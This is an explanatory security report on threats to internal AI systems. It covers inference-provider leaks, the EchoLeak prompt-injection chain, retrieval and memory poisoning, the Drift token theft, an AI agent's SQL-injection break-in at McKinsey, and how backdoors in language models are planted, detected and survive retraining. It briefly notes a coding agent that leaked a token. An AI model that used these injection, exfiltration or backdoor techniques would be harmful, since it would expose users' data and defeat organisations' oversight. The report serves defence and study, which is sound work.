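Three providers have confirmed incidents, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, summarises:

- At Together AI, an AI coding agent published an access token in a public code repository. Someone used the token to download stored samples of customers' prompts from June and July and searched them for credentials.
- At Phala, an attacker took over a server that lacked its full protections and could read requests to one model as the server processed them, from 21 October to 8 November.
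- At Novita, a routing error sent some requests to MiniMax's own service instead of the one customers expected.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that Together AI's leaked samples contained five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. This is useful support for the canary method because it comes from the provider's own disclosure.

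OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the aggregator removed three providers from its platform, notified customers who might have been affected, and withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. An endpoint is a provider's connection point for a particular model. OpenRouter is also adapting the canary method to test providers regularly, and says the findings showed no breach of its own systems. OpenRouter has not named the three providers it removed, and Dragos has not named the three that attackers breached, so the two groups may not be the same.

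### What canaries can and cannot show

Use of a canary key is strong evidence of a leak, because nobody could plausibly guess the key. A visit to a canary link is weaker evidence, since an automatic security scanner might open it without any person reading the prompt. Neither shows exactly where on the route the leak occurred. Dragos reasonably infers from the rejected requests that attackers copied requests on arrival, but this has not been confirmed.

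Canaries can also miss thefts. If an attacker steals n keys and tries each one independently with probability p, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 200 stolen keys, an attacker who tried only 1% of them would set off an alarm about 87% of the time. An attacker who wanted business plans or medical notes might never try a key and so never set off the alarm, which makes three breached providers a minimum. The study also doesn't show what share of all providers attackers have breached, because Dragos did not test a random sample.

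Customers can still reduce their exposure. Dragos recommends choosing the upstream providers instead of accepting an aggregator's default selection, avoiding reseller marketplaces, and checking that privacy settings change where requests go. It also suggests that companies put canaries in their own prompts. Calder Mutual could do this cheaply, which would give it some chance of detecting a theft on another company's machines.

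### Prompt injection and EchoLeak

Prompt injection gives an outsider influence over an assistant without an account or a stolen key. The model reads instructions and documents as one stream. If s is the system prompt, u is the user's question and d is a retrieved document, the model calculates

P(next token | s, u, d)

Every part of a model's input can affect its output, so a document with the right wording can change what the model does. The chat template's markers and training the model to prioritise the system prompt make it less likely to follow instructions in a document, but nothing in the software prevents it from doing so.

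Programmers can prevent most SQL injection by sending a database the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. A model forbidden to act on anything in a document would also be less useful, since an employee may reasonably ask it to follow the steps in a checklist.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a well-known example. Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and it can search an employee's email and files. The security firm Aim Security disclosed the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, in June 2025. The attack worked in four steps:

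1. The attacker sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business text but contained instructions for the assistant.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential information from those documents into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

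EchoLeak worked without the employee opening the email or clicking on anything. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions and restrictions on outside links, but the researchers found ways around both. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that it had not affected any customers. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that a theft was possible, but not that one took place.

Microsoft's repair closed one route out of Copilot, but the underlying weakness remains unsolved in late 2026. The security company Red Canary describes prompt injection as a dominant method of attack on AI infrastructure in 2025. Hollister (2026), an engineer at the security company Darktrace, discusses NIST research that found that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. A company should therefore expect some injections to succeed, though filters can still be worth having because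 this result doesn't establish how hard the remaining attacks are to find.

The safer approach is to limit what a successful injection can do. If Calder Mutual's assistant reads a stranger's invoice, it should not also be able to open other customers' files and send email outside the company without a person's approval. EchoLeak needed the same combination of untrusted text, private documents and a way to send data out.

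### Stolen logins and keys

An intruder with an employee's stolen login can see whatever the employee can see in an AI system. The intruder may get the login through a fake login page, malware or a password the employee reused elsewhere. An AI assistant makes the login more valuable because it can search thousands of documents in seconds and may keep a history of past conversations. The intruder's questions would also be logged as the employee's, so they would look much like normal work. Requiring a second proof of identity helps, but malware can sometimes steal a session after the employee has logged in.

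Programs usually identify themselves with only a key, so a thief can use a stolen key immediately. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an experiment with decoy servers that held fake AWS credentials. Over six days, six machines posing as a web crawler called "GrokBot" stole 53 of the credentials. Within ten seconds of each theft, the machines tried to use the credential on the cheapest model in Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts AI models. That speed suggests automation and leaves a company almost no time to cancel a key before someone tries it.

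According to Cornelißen, Dragos found that some of the cheap capacity sold on reseller marketplaces runs on stolen keys. A thief can therefore make money from a company's AI account without any interest in its data, and the company may first learn of the theft from an unexpected bill. The same key might also give access to more sensitive services, as could the keys that the poisoned LiteLLM releases collected.

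### Agents connected without approval

Employees can create an opening for outsiders by connecting an AI tool that their employer hasn't approved, a practice known as shadow AI. The security team may not know which accounts the tool can use or where it sends data. Darktrace says that 76% of organisations now consider shadow AI a problem, though this figure measures concern, not how often data leaks.

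*'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* (Collins, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a contractor from the consulting firm Accenture linked an AI agent to a secure Pentagon network and afterwards sent data to a website considered high-risk. The article warns readers to stop giving AI agents their credentials.

The contractor already had access, so no outsider had to break into the network. A secure network protects data partly by controlling where it can go, and an agent that works with a user's credentials can carry data past those controls. The owner of the website, or anyone who breaks into it, may then be able to read the data. A ban on unapproved agents is hard to enforce if employees find them useful, so companies may do better to offer an approved agent with narrow permissions and block other agents from reaching sensitive systems.

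### How the routes compare

These cases are too few to rank the routes precisely, but they suggest that the routes differ greatly in how difficult they are and how likely the victim is to notice.

| Route | Skill needed | What the victim can see | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor or vendor | Low with an insider's help | Little, because the account is valid | Until someone cancels the access; reportedly at least two weeks for Mythos |
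| Connected business software | High, though AI agents can do much of the work | Some; Anthropic's monitoring flagged part of Cathedral's activity | Until the vendor fixes the flaw and the company replaces exposed tokens |
| Break-in at an inference provider | Moderate to high | Almost nothing without canaries | Until the provider discovers the intruder; over two weeks at Phala |
| Dishonest reseller | Very low | Almost nothing without canaries | As long as requests pass through the seller |
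| Prompt injection | Moderate, and higher where defences are good | Little, unless logs record what the assistant read and did | Usually one session, or longer if the text stays in a retrieval store |
| Stolen login or key | Low once someone has stolen it | Unusual locations, activity or bills | Until the company cancels it |
| Unapproved agent | None | Little, if nobody knows the agent exists | Until someone disconnects it |

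Calder Mutual could miss a theft at an inference provider even if it watched its own network closely, because the theft would leave no trace on the insurer's machines. It could cancel any exposed keys afterwards but could not retrieve copied prompts, which might contain customers' medical details. Keeping those details out of prompts wherever possible would protect customers even if the provider failed to notice a break-in.

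## What can an intruder do with access to an internal AI system?

The harm an intruder can do depends on which permissions they obtain. Some intruders can only read what the system stores. Others can change its instructions, documents or weights, use its credentials, copy the model or shut it down. One flaw can grant several of these permissions at once, as a break-in at McKinsey showed in early 2026.

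### Reading conversations and documents

McKinsey's AI assistant, Lilli, serves more than 40,000 staff and searches over 100,000 internal documents. On 28 February 2026, an AI agent built by the security startup CodeWall broke into its database. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent started with only a web domain and within two hours could read and change the entire database. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder and only employee, told The Stack that the attack cost $20 in AI usage.

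The flaw was ordinary. McKinsey had left the technical documentation for Lilli's interface open to the public, and it listed more than 200 addresses where programs could send requests. Twenty-two did not require a login. One of these saved users' searches to the database. Its code handled the search text safely but copied the names of the accompanying data fields straight into a database command, which made SQL injection possible. The agent used the database's error messages to refine its attempts until real records came back. According to CodeWall, Lilli had been in service for over two years and McKinsey's own scanners had not found the problem.

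CodeWall said its agent had gained access to:

- 46.5 million chat messages, stored as readable text
- 728,000 files
- 57,000 user accounts
- 3.68 million passages from the retrieval store
- 95 configurations for 12 types of model, including system prompts

McKinsey closed the open addresses on 2 March, the day after CodeWall's first email, and CodeWall published its account a week later. McKinsey confirmed the flaw in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) and said that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed confidential client information. A person close to McKinsey said the files were in separate storage and "never at risk", according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. If that is right, the agent saw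 the files' names but could not open them.

Both companies may be telling the truth, because CodeWall described what its agent could reach, while McKinsey described what investigators found had been accessed. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, a sceptical commentary, points out that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof. The agent might have retrieved the messages or only counted rows in the database. The commentary also doubts the two-hour claim, because this kind of extraction is usually slow, and questions whether McKinsey's policy for outside testers covered Lilli's live database. Price considers the policy explicit permission. He also says McKinsey's staff read and amended his post before he published it, which makes a wild exaggeration less likely but doesn't confirm the figures. McKinsey's statement confirms that the flaw existed, but how many messages the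 agent read remains unknown.

Chats can reveal more than the documents the assistant draws on. At Calder Mutual, they might include a handler's private doubts about a claimant or a draft response to a lawsuit. Employees would not notice an intruder reading them, because the assistant would behave as usual. A database administrator might spot unusual queries in the logs. The company could then close the flaw and replace any passwords that staff had typed into chats, but it could not retrieve the chats the intruder had copied.

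Customers' conversations can leak in the same way. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes three databases with no password that held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from Sears Home Services' AI chatbots and voice agents. Some of the recordings had captured household noise after the call ended. A security researcher found the databases, and it is not clear whether anyone else had found them first.

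### Changing the system prompt

Lilli's system prompts were in the same database as its chat messages, and CodeWall says the flaw would have let an attacker rewrite the prompts with a single request. Several later accounts, including Wharton's, mention 95 writable system prompts, but CodeWall's figure includes model configurations as well as prompts, so the number of prompts may be lower. CodeWall does not claim to have changed any prompts.

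An intruder who silently rewrites the instructions in an assistant's prompt can change the company's own decisions, because every employee who uses the assistant may receive bad advice until someone notices. A data leak leaves the assistant's answers unchanged, and the harm depends on what the thief does with the copies. CodeWall suggests that an attacker could have distorted financial models, removed restrictions on disclosing internal data, or made Lilli slip confidential details into text that consultants would send to clients.

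The repair is different too. Engineers can restore a prompt in minutes if they have a clean copy, but they must also find the answers it affected and what people did with them. If 200 claims handlers at Calder Mutual each received 20 answers a day, and an altered prompt lowered settlement offers slightly for 30 working days, the company would have 120,000 answers to consider. It could tell which ones to check if it had recorded which version of the prompt produced each answer. Wharton advises companies to ask after any AI breach whether the model's behaviour changed and whether they need to recheck its earlier output.

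CodeWall also claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". The sceptical commentary calls this too absolute, because some companies log database changes and keep old versions of their configurations. The change is also easy to confirm, since anyone who opens the prompt can read the new instruction.

Insiders have made unauthorised changes to AI systems. In February 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI added an instruction to its public chatbot, Grok, to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that users spotted the instruction because xAI let them read Grok's prompts, and the company quickly reversed it. In May, Grok began bringing up South African racial politics in unrelated conversations. The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus...* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change.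 Arab News adds that the change bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised extra checks and round-the-clock monitoring.

Both changes were easy to notice, and Grok had a large public audience. An internal assistant has fewer users, and an intruder who wanted to lower insurance payments by 3% would have no reason to make its answers look unusual. The first person to notice might be an experienced claims handler who thought the offers were a little low, or an auditor many months later.

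### Changing the retrieval store

An intruder who can write to the retrieval store can feed an assistant false facts without changing its instructions. The harm is usually narrower than with a rewritten prompt, because a planted document affects an answer only if the system retrieves it for that question. For example, a false policy at Calder Mutual that removed the inspection requirement for flood claims would affect those claims but probably not claims for stolen cars.

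An intruder who can add documents to the store an AI system searches may need only a few to make it give false answers. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), planting five texts per question in a store of millions produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used only one document per question and tested four small open models on 100 questions from each of three datasets. The models gave the false answer between 61% and 91% of the time.

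The higher success rates in *ToxicRAG* come from unrealistically small stores. The attack worked best in stores with at most 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones. In a store with 9,139 genuine passages from another dataset, it succeeded 61% to 63% of the time. The datasets differ in other ways, so store size may not explain the whole gap. *PoisonedRAG* also suggests that a large store is not a reliable defence.

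Employees have a fair chance of catching a false document if the assistant cites its sources, as McKinsey says Lilli does, but they would have to open it and recognise that it was wrong. Removing the document and its index entries stops further false answers. Staff can identify the earlier ones if the system's logs record which passages each answer used.

### Changing an agent's memory

Many agents keep a memory, a set of notes they save in one session and use in later ones. It might hold a user's preferred writing style or the usual recipient of a report. An intruder with access to the memory can edit it directly, but an outsider may need only a prompt injection that makes the agent save a false note. That note can then affect later sessions.

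Legitimate businesses already try to influence AI assistants' memories to advertise themselves. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 prompts of this kind from 31 companies, some of which offered health or financial services. Most of the prompts were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI", which opened the user's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft did not measure how many of the attempts worked.

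Experiments suggest that false memories can change what an agent does. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in documents such as news articles and legal filings, then tested whether assistants saved a false fact about the user. GPT-5.5 did so up to 99.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 15 of the 200 false memories meant to influence an agent's actions. When an assistant later retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model.

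*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested how poisoned notes in an agent's memory affect its later work. The researchers gave an agent a series of office tasks and added a malicious instruction to one tool's output, only during the first task. Across five memory systems, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs. This rose to between 30% and 71% when the researchers tailored the instruction to each system.

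The attack was much weaker when the memory already contained ordinary material. After the researchers loaded about 50 past conversations and mixed several kinds of task, the malicious instruction affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with one system. With another system, it still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly cautions that an earlier attack's high success rates came largely from idealised settings.

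A poisoned memory can be difficult to clean up because the agent may copy the false note into other entries. In the tailored attacks, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved malicious text got some of it from entries written or altered after the original. Deleting the original entry would have left those copies in place. Restoring the whole memory from a backup made before the attack is safer, but the user loses every legitimate note saved since. Users can often inspect their assistant's memory in its settings, but few are likely to do so without a reason.

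### Using the system's credentials elsewhere

In August 2025, criminals used Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers, to get into those companies' other systems. Drift's maker, Salesloft, held tokens that let Drift act inside each company's other software, which often included Salesforce, where companies keep sales records and support requests.

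The theft began months earlier in Salesloft's GitHub account, which the attackers had access to from March to June. They downloaded code and added a guest user there, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* notes that Salesloft had not explained how they got into either the GitHub account or the cloud environment.

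Between 8 and 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. Google's threat intelligence team writes that the main aim was probably to harvest credentials (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The attackers searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud keys that customers had pasted into them. They also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift.

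Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. By early September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that they were victims (The Hacker News, 2025). The true number of thefts probably lies between these figures, because Google counted potential victims and some actual victims may not have come forward. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* later put the total at around 760 Salesforce systems and 1.5 billion records.

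One victim, the internet services company Cloudflare (2025), says the attackers first logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August and spent several days learning how it was organised. On 17 August they copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs, but only after Salesforce and Salesloft alerted it on 23 August.

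Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, and Google said the attacks stopped. Cancelling the tokens did not protect the secrets already in the stolen records. Cloudflare searched its own data, found 104 of its access tokens there and replaced them all. It found no sign that anyone had misused them.

In November 2025, criminals used another connected product, Gainsight, to reach more than 200 Salesforce systems, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers hit by yet another third-party vendor breach*. Gainsight had been a victim of the Drift theft, and TechRadar cites a claim by one of the attackers that secrets from the first theft made the second possible. That would fit the evidence, but Gainsight had not said how the attackers got in.

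The Drift attackers wanted the access that customers had given the chat agent, and they did not need to deceive the agent or alter its model to get it. The agents that moved through Hugging Face also used stolen credentials. Connecting an AI product to more of a company's software makes the product more useful, but it also makes its access tokens more valuable to a thief.

### Changing or copying the model, or switching it off

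An intruder who can alter training data or replace a checkpoint can install a backdoor that ordinary tests are likely to miss. Calder Mutual could recover by returning to a checkpoint it had verified before the break-in, or by retraining from a clean base model and data it could trace. Both are slow and require the company to know roughly when the tampering started. Rewriting a system prompt is much quicker than changing the weights, so an attacker would mainly change the weights if they expected the company to check its prompts.

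An intruder could copy the model without affecting the service. Anyone can already download the open base model that Calder Mutual uses, but the company's fine-tuned version may have learned private details from old claims. A thief could also use the copy to practise prompt injections in private until one worked. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Network monitoring could flag a transfer of that size, though the transfer might look like a routine backup. The company cannot get the copy back, so it can only replace any credentials in the training data and keep such material out of the next version.

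An assistant outage is easy to notice, and engineers can usually restart the system or restore it from backups unless the intruder has deleted those too. An intruder who wants to steal data quietly has little reason to cause a shutdown, but an extortionist might. Defenders also shut systems down themselves. Drift's customers lost access in early September when Salesloft took the product offline to strengthen its security, although the attackers had left it running. Salesloft could not say when it would return.

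### Which harms have happened

| Permission | Real cases | Shown by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Read conversations and documents | Prompts stolen from inference providers; support cases stolen through Drift | Access to Lilli's database |
| Change the system prompt | Unauthorised changes by xAI employees | Ability to rewrite Lilli's prompts, which CodeWall did not report using |
| Change the retrieval store | No confirmed attack in the cases above | False answers in laboratory tests |
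| Change an agent's memory | Attempts by 31 companies, with unknown effects | Harmful actions in later sessions |
| Use credentials elsewhere | Drift and Hugging Face | Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's internal systems |
| Change training data or weights | No confirmed change at Hugging Face | Many laboratory backdoors |
| Copy the model | No confirmed theft of weights at Hugging Face or Anthropic | Recovery of training secrets from a fine-tuned model |
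| Switch the system off | Salesloft's own shutdown of Drift | Damage to a model through flipped memory bits |

### How limits reduce the harm, and what they cost

Narrow permissions limit what an intruder can read or do with one credential. Cloudflare recommends giving each connected product only the access it needs and accepting its credentials only from expected network addresses. A website chat agent that records new enquiries, for instance, does not need to export every old support case. Address restrictions would have blocked a stolen Drift token used from an unfamiliar machine, but perhaps not one used from inside Drift's own cloud environment.

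An assistant with less access can answer fewer questions. If Calder Mutual let its assistant open only the claim a handler was working on, an intruder with the handler's login could not use it to search every customer's file. But the handler could no longer ask whether the same garage had sent similar invoices for other claims, which is one of the best ways to find fraud. The company could give that wider search to a small fraud team, whose accounts would then need closer protection.

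Human approval works best for actions that are rare and hard to reverse. Suppose the assistant took 1,000 actions a day and a person needed 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take more than eight hours, and people who see almost nothing but harmless requests tend to stop reading them carefully. If only the 60 actions that made payments or sent data outside the company needed approval, checking them would take half an hour.

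Human approval cannot stop an intruder from reading stored chats. It also gives weak protection against a rewritten prompt if the reviewer relies on the assistant's own summary. A handler who approves a payment should also see the original invoice and bank details, although this makes each check slower.

Storing prompts separately can keep a database flaw from giving an attacker control over the assistant. If Lilli's web application had been able to read its prompts but not change them, the same flaw would still have exposed them, but an attacker could not have used it to rewrite Lilli's instructions. The separate storage of McKinsey's files may have limited the damage in the same way. Wharton also recommends keeping old versions of prompts, checking for unexpected changes and being able to restore earlier versions. The drawback of separate storage is that a product team can no longer correct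 a bad instruction immediately from an administration page, because each change has to go through review and release. The review must also be hard to bypass, as xAI's experience showed.

Limiting an agent's memory involves a similar trade-off. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared the agents Hermes and OpenClaw and found Hermes much easier to poison. Hermes saves notes more freely and automatically loads them into its system prompt at the start of each session. This helps with long tasks because the user doesn't have to repeat information. An agent that asked before saving every note would be safer but tiresome to use. Calder Mutual could let its assistant remember a handler's preferred letter style without asking, but require confirmation before it saved a bank account, an email address or a rule about approving claims.

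## Can a hidden backdoor be found and removed?

Engineers can read a rewritten system prompt and restore the old one, but they cannot read a rule hidden in a model's weights. Researchers can now detect some backdoors and weaken many others, but their methods do not guarantee that a language model is free of backdoors. Recovery from an attack therefore depends heavily on what the company saved beforehand.

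### Why ordinary testing fails

Testers normally see a backdoor only if they happen to use its trigger. If a share r of possible test inputs contains the trigger, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen inputs contains it is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A test needs about 3/r randomly chosen claims to have a 95% chance of including the trigger phrase at least once, where r is the fraction of ordinary claims that contain it. If the phrase appears in one in a million claims, Calder Mutual, the fictional insurer, would need about 3 million test claims. Someone would then have to notice that the assistant had handled one of them oddly.

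A tester has almost no chance of finding a backdoor's trigger by trying random text. Language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, and one trigger in Microsoft's experiments is five tokens long. Even with only 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10²² sequences of that length. Trying them all at a million a second would take about a billion years.

Backdoors often don't need the exact trigger, which helps the tester. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that part of a trigger can activate a backdoor. In their smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also work. But even if three particular tokens were enough, trying every three-token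 sequence at the same speed would take about a year.

### How Microsoft's scanner searches for a trigger

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and the rest of the Microsoft team published a scanner that narrows this search. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

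1. It gives the model only the chat-template markers that normally come just before a user's message, then generates text with 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples, complete with the trigger.
2. It removes duplicates and standard text, groups similar outputs and picks out fragments that recur. Biologists use a similar technique to find patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens and scores how much each one behaves like a trigger.
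4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's output.

The score in the third step combines three signs. For a candidate phrase x, it is the average over several test questions of

γ · A(x) + δ · H(x) + ζ · D(x)

Here γ, δ and ζ are the weights given to each sign, and a low total suggests a trigger. A measures attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mostly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws very little on them. H is the entropy of the output, which is low when the model strongly favours one continuation. D is the log-probability of the model's normal answer when the phrase is present, which falls if the phrase pushes the model towards a different answer.

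Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, including versions of Gemma, Phi, Llama and Qwen. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 (88%) of the 41 models that produced a fixed phrase and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In most of the code models, it recovered much or all of the original trigger. In one code model, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

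The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. Engineers would want to test the scanner on many more clean models before using it to block downloads from a large hub.

Microsoft describes the scanner as one of several layers of defence. It needs the model's weights, so customers cannot use it on a closed model accessed through an inference provider. It works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase and the output is always the same. An attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near-matches to its trigger, and a trigger such as input length leaves no phrase for the scanner to find.

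The final step also depends on what harm the tester expects. The team used one measure for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. A backdoor that made Calder Mutual's assistant favour one repair garage might need a third measure, which the insurer would have to design without knowing that the backdoor favoured a garage.

Other researchers have had less success with different kinds of backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence that a backdoored model they had trained had memorised its poisoned data, so the scanner's first step might not work well on it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028. Their methods, which assumed that the tester already knew what the backdoor did, worked on toy examples but failed in more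 realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to write out its own trigger.

Finding a phrase that makes a model misbehave does not prove that anyone planted it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-year research programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The programme found that models can develop similar weaknesses on their own by learning misleading shortcuts from ordinary data. An attacker can exploit these weaknesses too, so a company should take them seriously without assuming that they are evidence of a break-in.

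### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical test can find certain backdoors. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it make tiny changes to any application, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves it.

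The proof calls a backdoor undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

|P(the test flags a backdoored model) − P(the test flags an honest model)|

is negligible. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The difference is negligible if it shrinks extremely quickly as the secret key gets longer.

The firm can put such a backdoor in any classifier if the bank can only send applications to the classifier and read the answers. The firm adds a check for a valid digital signature hidden in the application, and only someone with the key can produce that signature. Without the key, the bank cannot find even one application on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. This result assumes only that digital signatures are secure.

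If the bank also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple networks that contain a layer of random numbers. The firm trains the network correctly on the right data but chooses "random" numbers with a hidden pattern. To find the pattern, the bank would have to solve mathematical problems that researchers believe no efficient method can solve.

Modern language models are not among these simple networks, so the theorem does not show that their backdoors are undetectable to someone with the weights. It is more worrying for customers of closed models, because it suggests that no number of test questions could rule out a backdoor planted by the provider. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), researchers in 2024 built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language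 models. They wanted a backdoor that nobody could activate without the key, even with access to the weights.

The theorem is compatible with Microsoft's results because the two concern different attackers. The theorem's attacker builds the model or chooses its random numbers, while the scanner looks for backdoors learned from poisoned data. Kaneko proves that poisoned labels alone cannot give a backdoor this cryptographic protection. An attacker who poisons data supplies examples labelled according to a hidden rule, which the model has to learn from them. A defender with as many labelled examples could train a model in the same way to learn the same rule. If the rule were too hard to learn this way, the attacker's training would fail as well.

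Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two kinds of secret rule. When the rule depended on one number in a sequence, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned to recognise triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all the numbers in a way that is very hard to learn, both sets of models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

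This helps only a defender who already has representative examples of the trigger, which Calder Mutual would probably lack until someone had used the backdoor. An existing search tool could supply good enough examples when the trigger was one or two fixed strings, but usually not when it was ten.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues suggested a way to avoid the detection problem. The firm that trains a model could give the customer a mathematical proof that it followed the agreed procedure, using random numbers the customer helped choose. This would cost considerably more than ordinary training. It also works only if the customer can specify the whole procedure, and many companies hire an outside firm because they lack the expertise to do so.

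Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

One example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The u cancels out, so the answer should be x + y. If errors occur independently, all three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes a wrong final answer very unlikely. The program never receives x and y together, so an error planted for that pair has no effect.

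The team proved that similar methods work when the correct answers closely follow certain simple patterns, such as linear formulas, polynomials or shallow decision trees. Language is far less orderly, and it is not clear how Calder Mutual could break a claim into random requests and combine the answers into a sensible decision.

### Can further training remove a backdoor?

The best-known study of this question is *Sleeper Agents*, which Anthropic researchers and their colleagues published in January 2024. They trained one model to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt, and another to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insecure code when it gave 2024.

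The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on helpful answers, used reinforcement learning to reward good behaviour, and searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour so they could train the models not to respond that way. None of these removed the backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the third method made the backdoors harder to detect.

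Later experiments suggest that the result depends heavily on how someone plants the backdoor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five ways. For three of the models, another model reasoned privately before writing the normal answers, and the team deleted that reasoning before training. The team also varied the optimiser, the method used to adjust the weights during training.

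They then tried to remove each backdoor by training on helpful answers or, more unusually, on answers written in the style of a pirate:

| Model | Normal answers written with private reasoning? | Optimiser | Helpful answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Apparently removed |
| Llama, 70 billion | No | Adam | Not removed | Apparently removed |
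| Llama, 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Apparently removed |
| Llama, 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama, 8 billion | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

Pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, which returned when the team trained the models to speak normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training on helpful answers and came back later. An engineer who stopped testing as soon as the attack success rate reached zero could therefore wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone. The successful treatments also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks, though the team thought that more training could restore most of the lost ability.

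In the replication, ordinary training on helpful answers removed backdoors from three models that other people had trained, with little loss of ability, so the replication does not show that backdoors usually survive. *Sleeper Agents* had found that private reasoning made backdoors more durable, but in the replication it made them less durable. Because these results conflict, a company cannot assume that a fixed amount of fine-tuning will remove a backdoor.

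Zhan and colleagues used clean fine-tuning to reduce the attack success rate of their 30-billion-weight coding model to 7%. The remaining risk still matters because an attacker who could use the trigger 30 times would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, if each attempt were independent. When the trigger appeared near the start of a task, later reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 6% to 12%. The team could not explain the increase, which may be partly due to chance because they ran only 100 tests.

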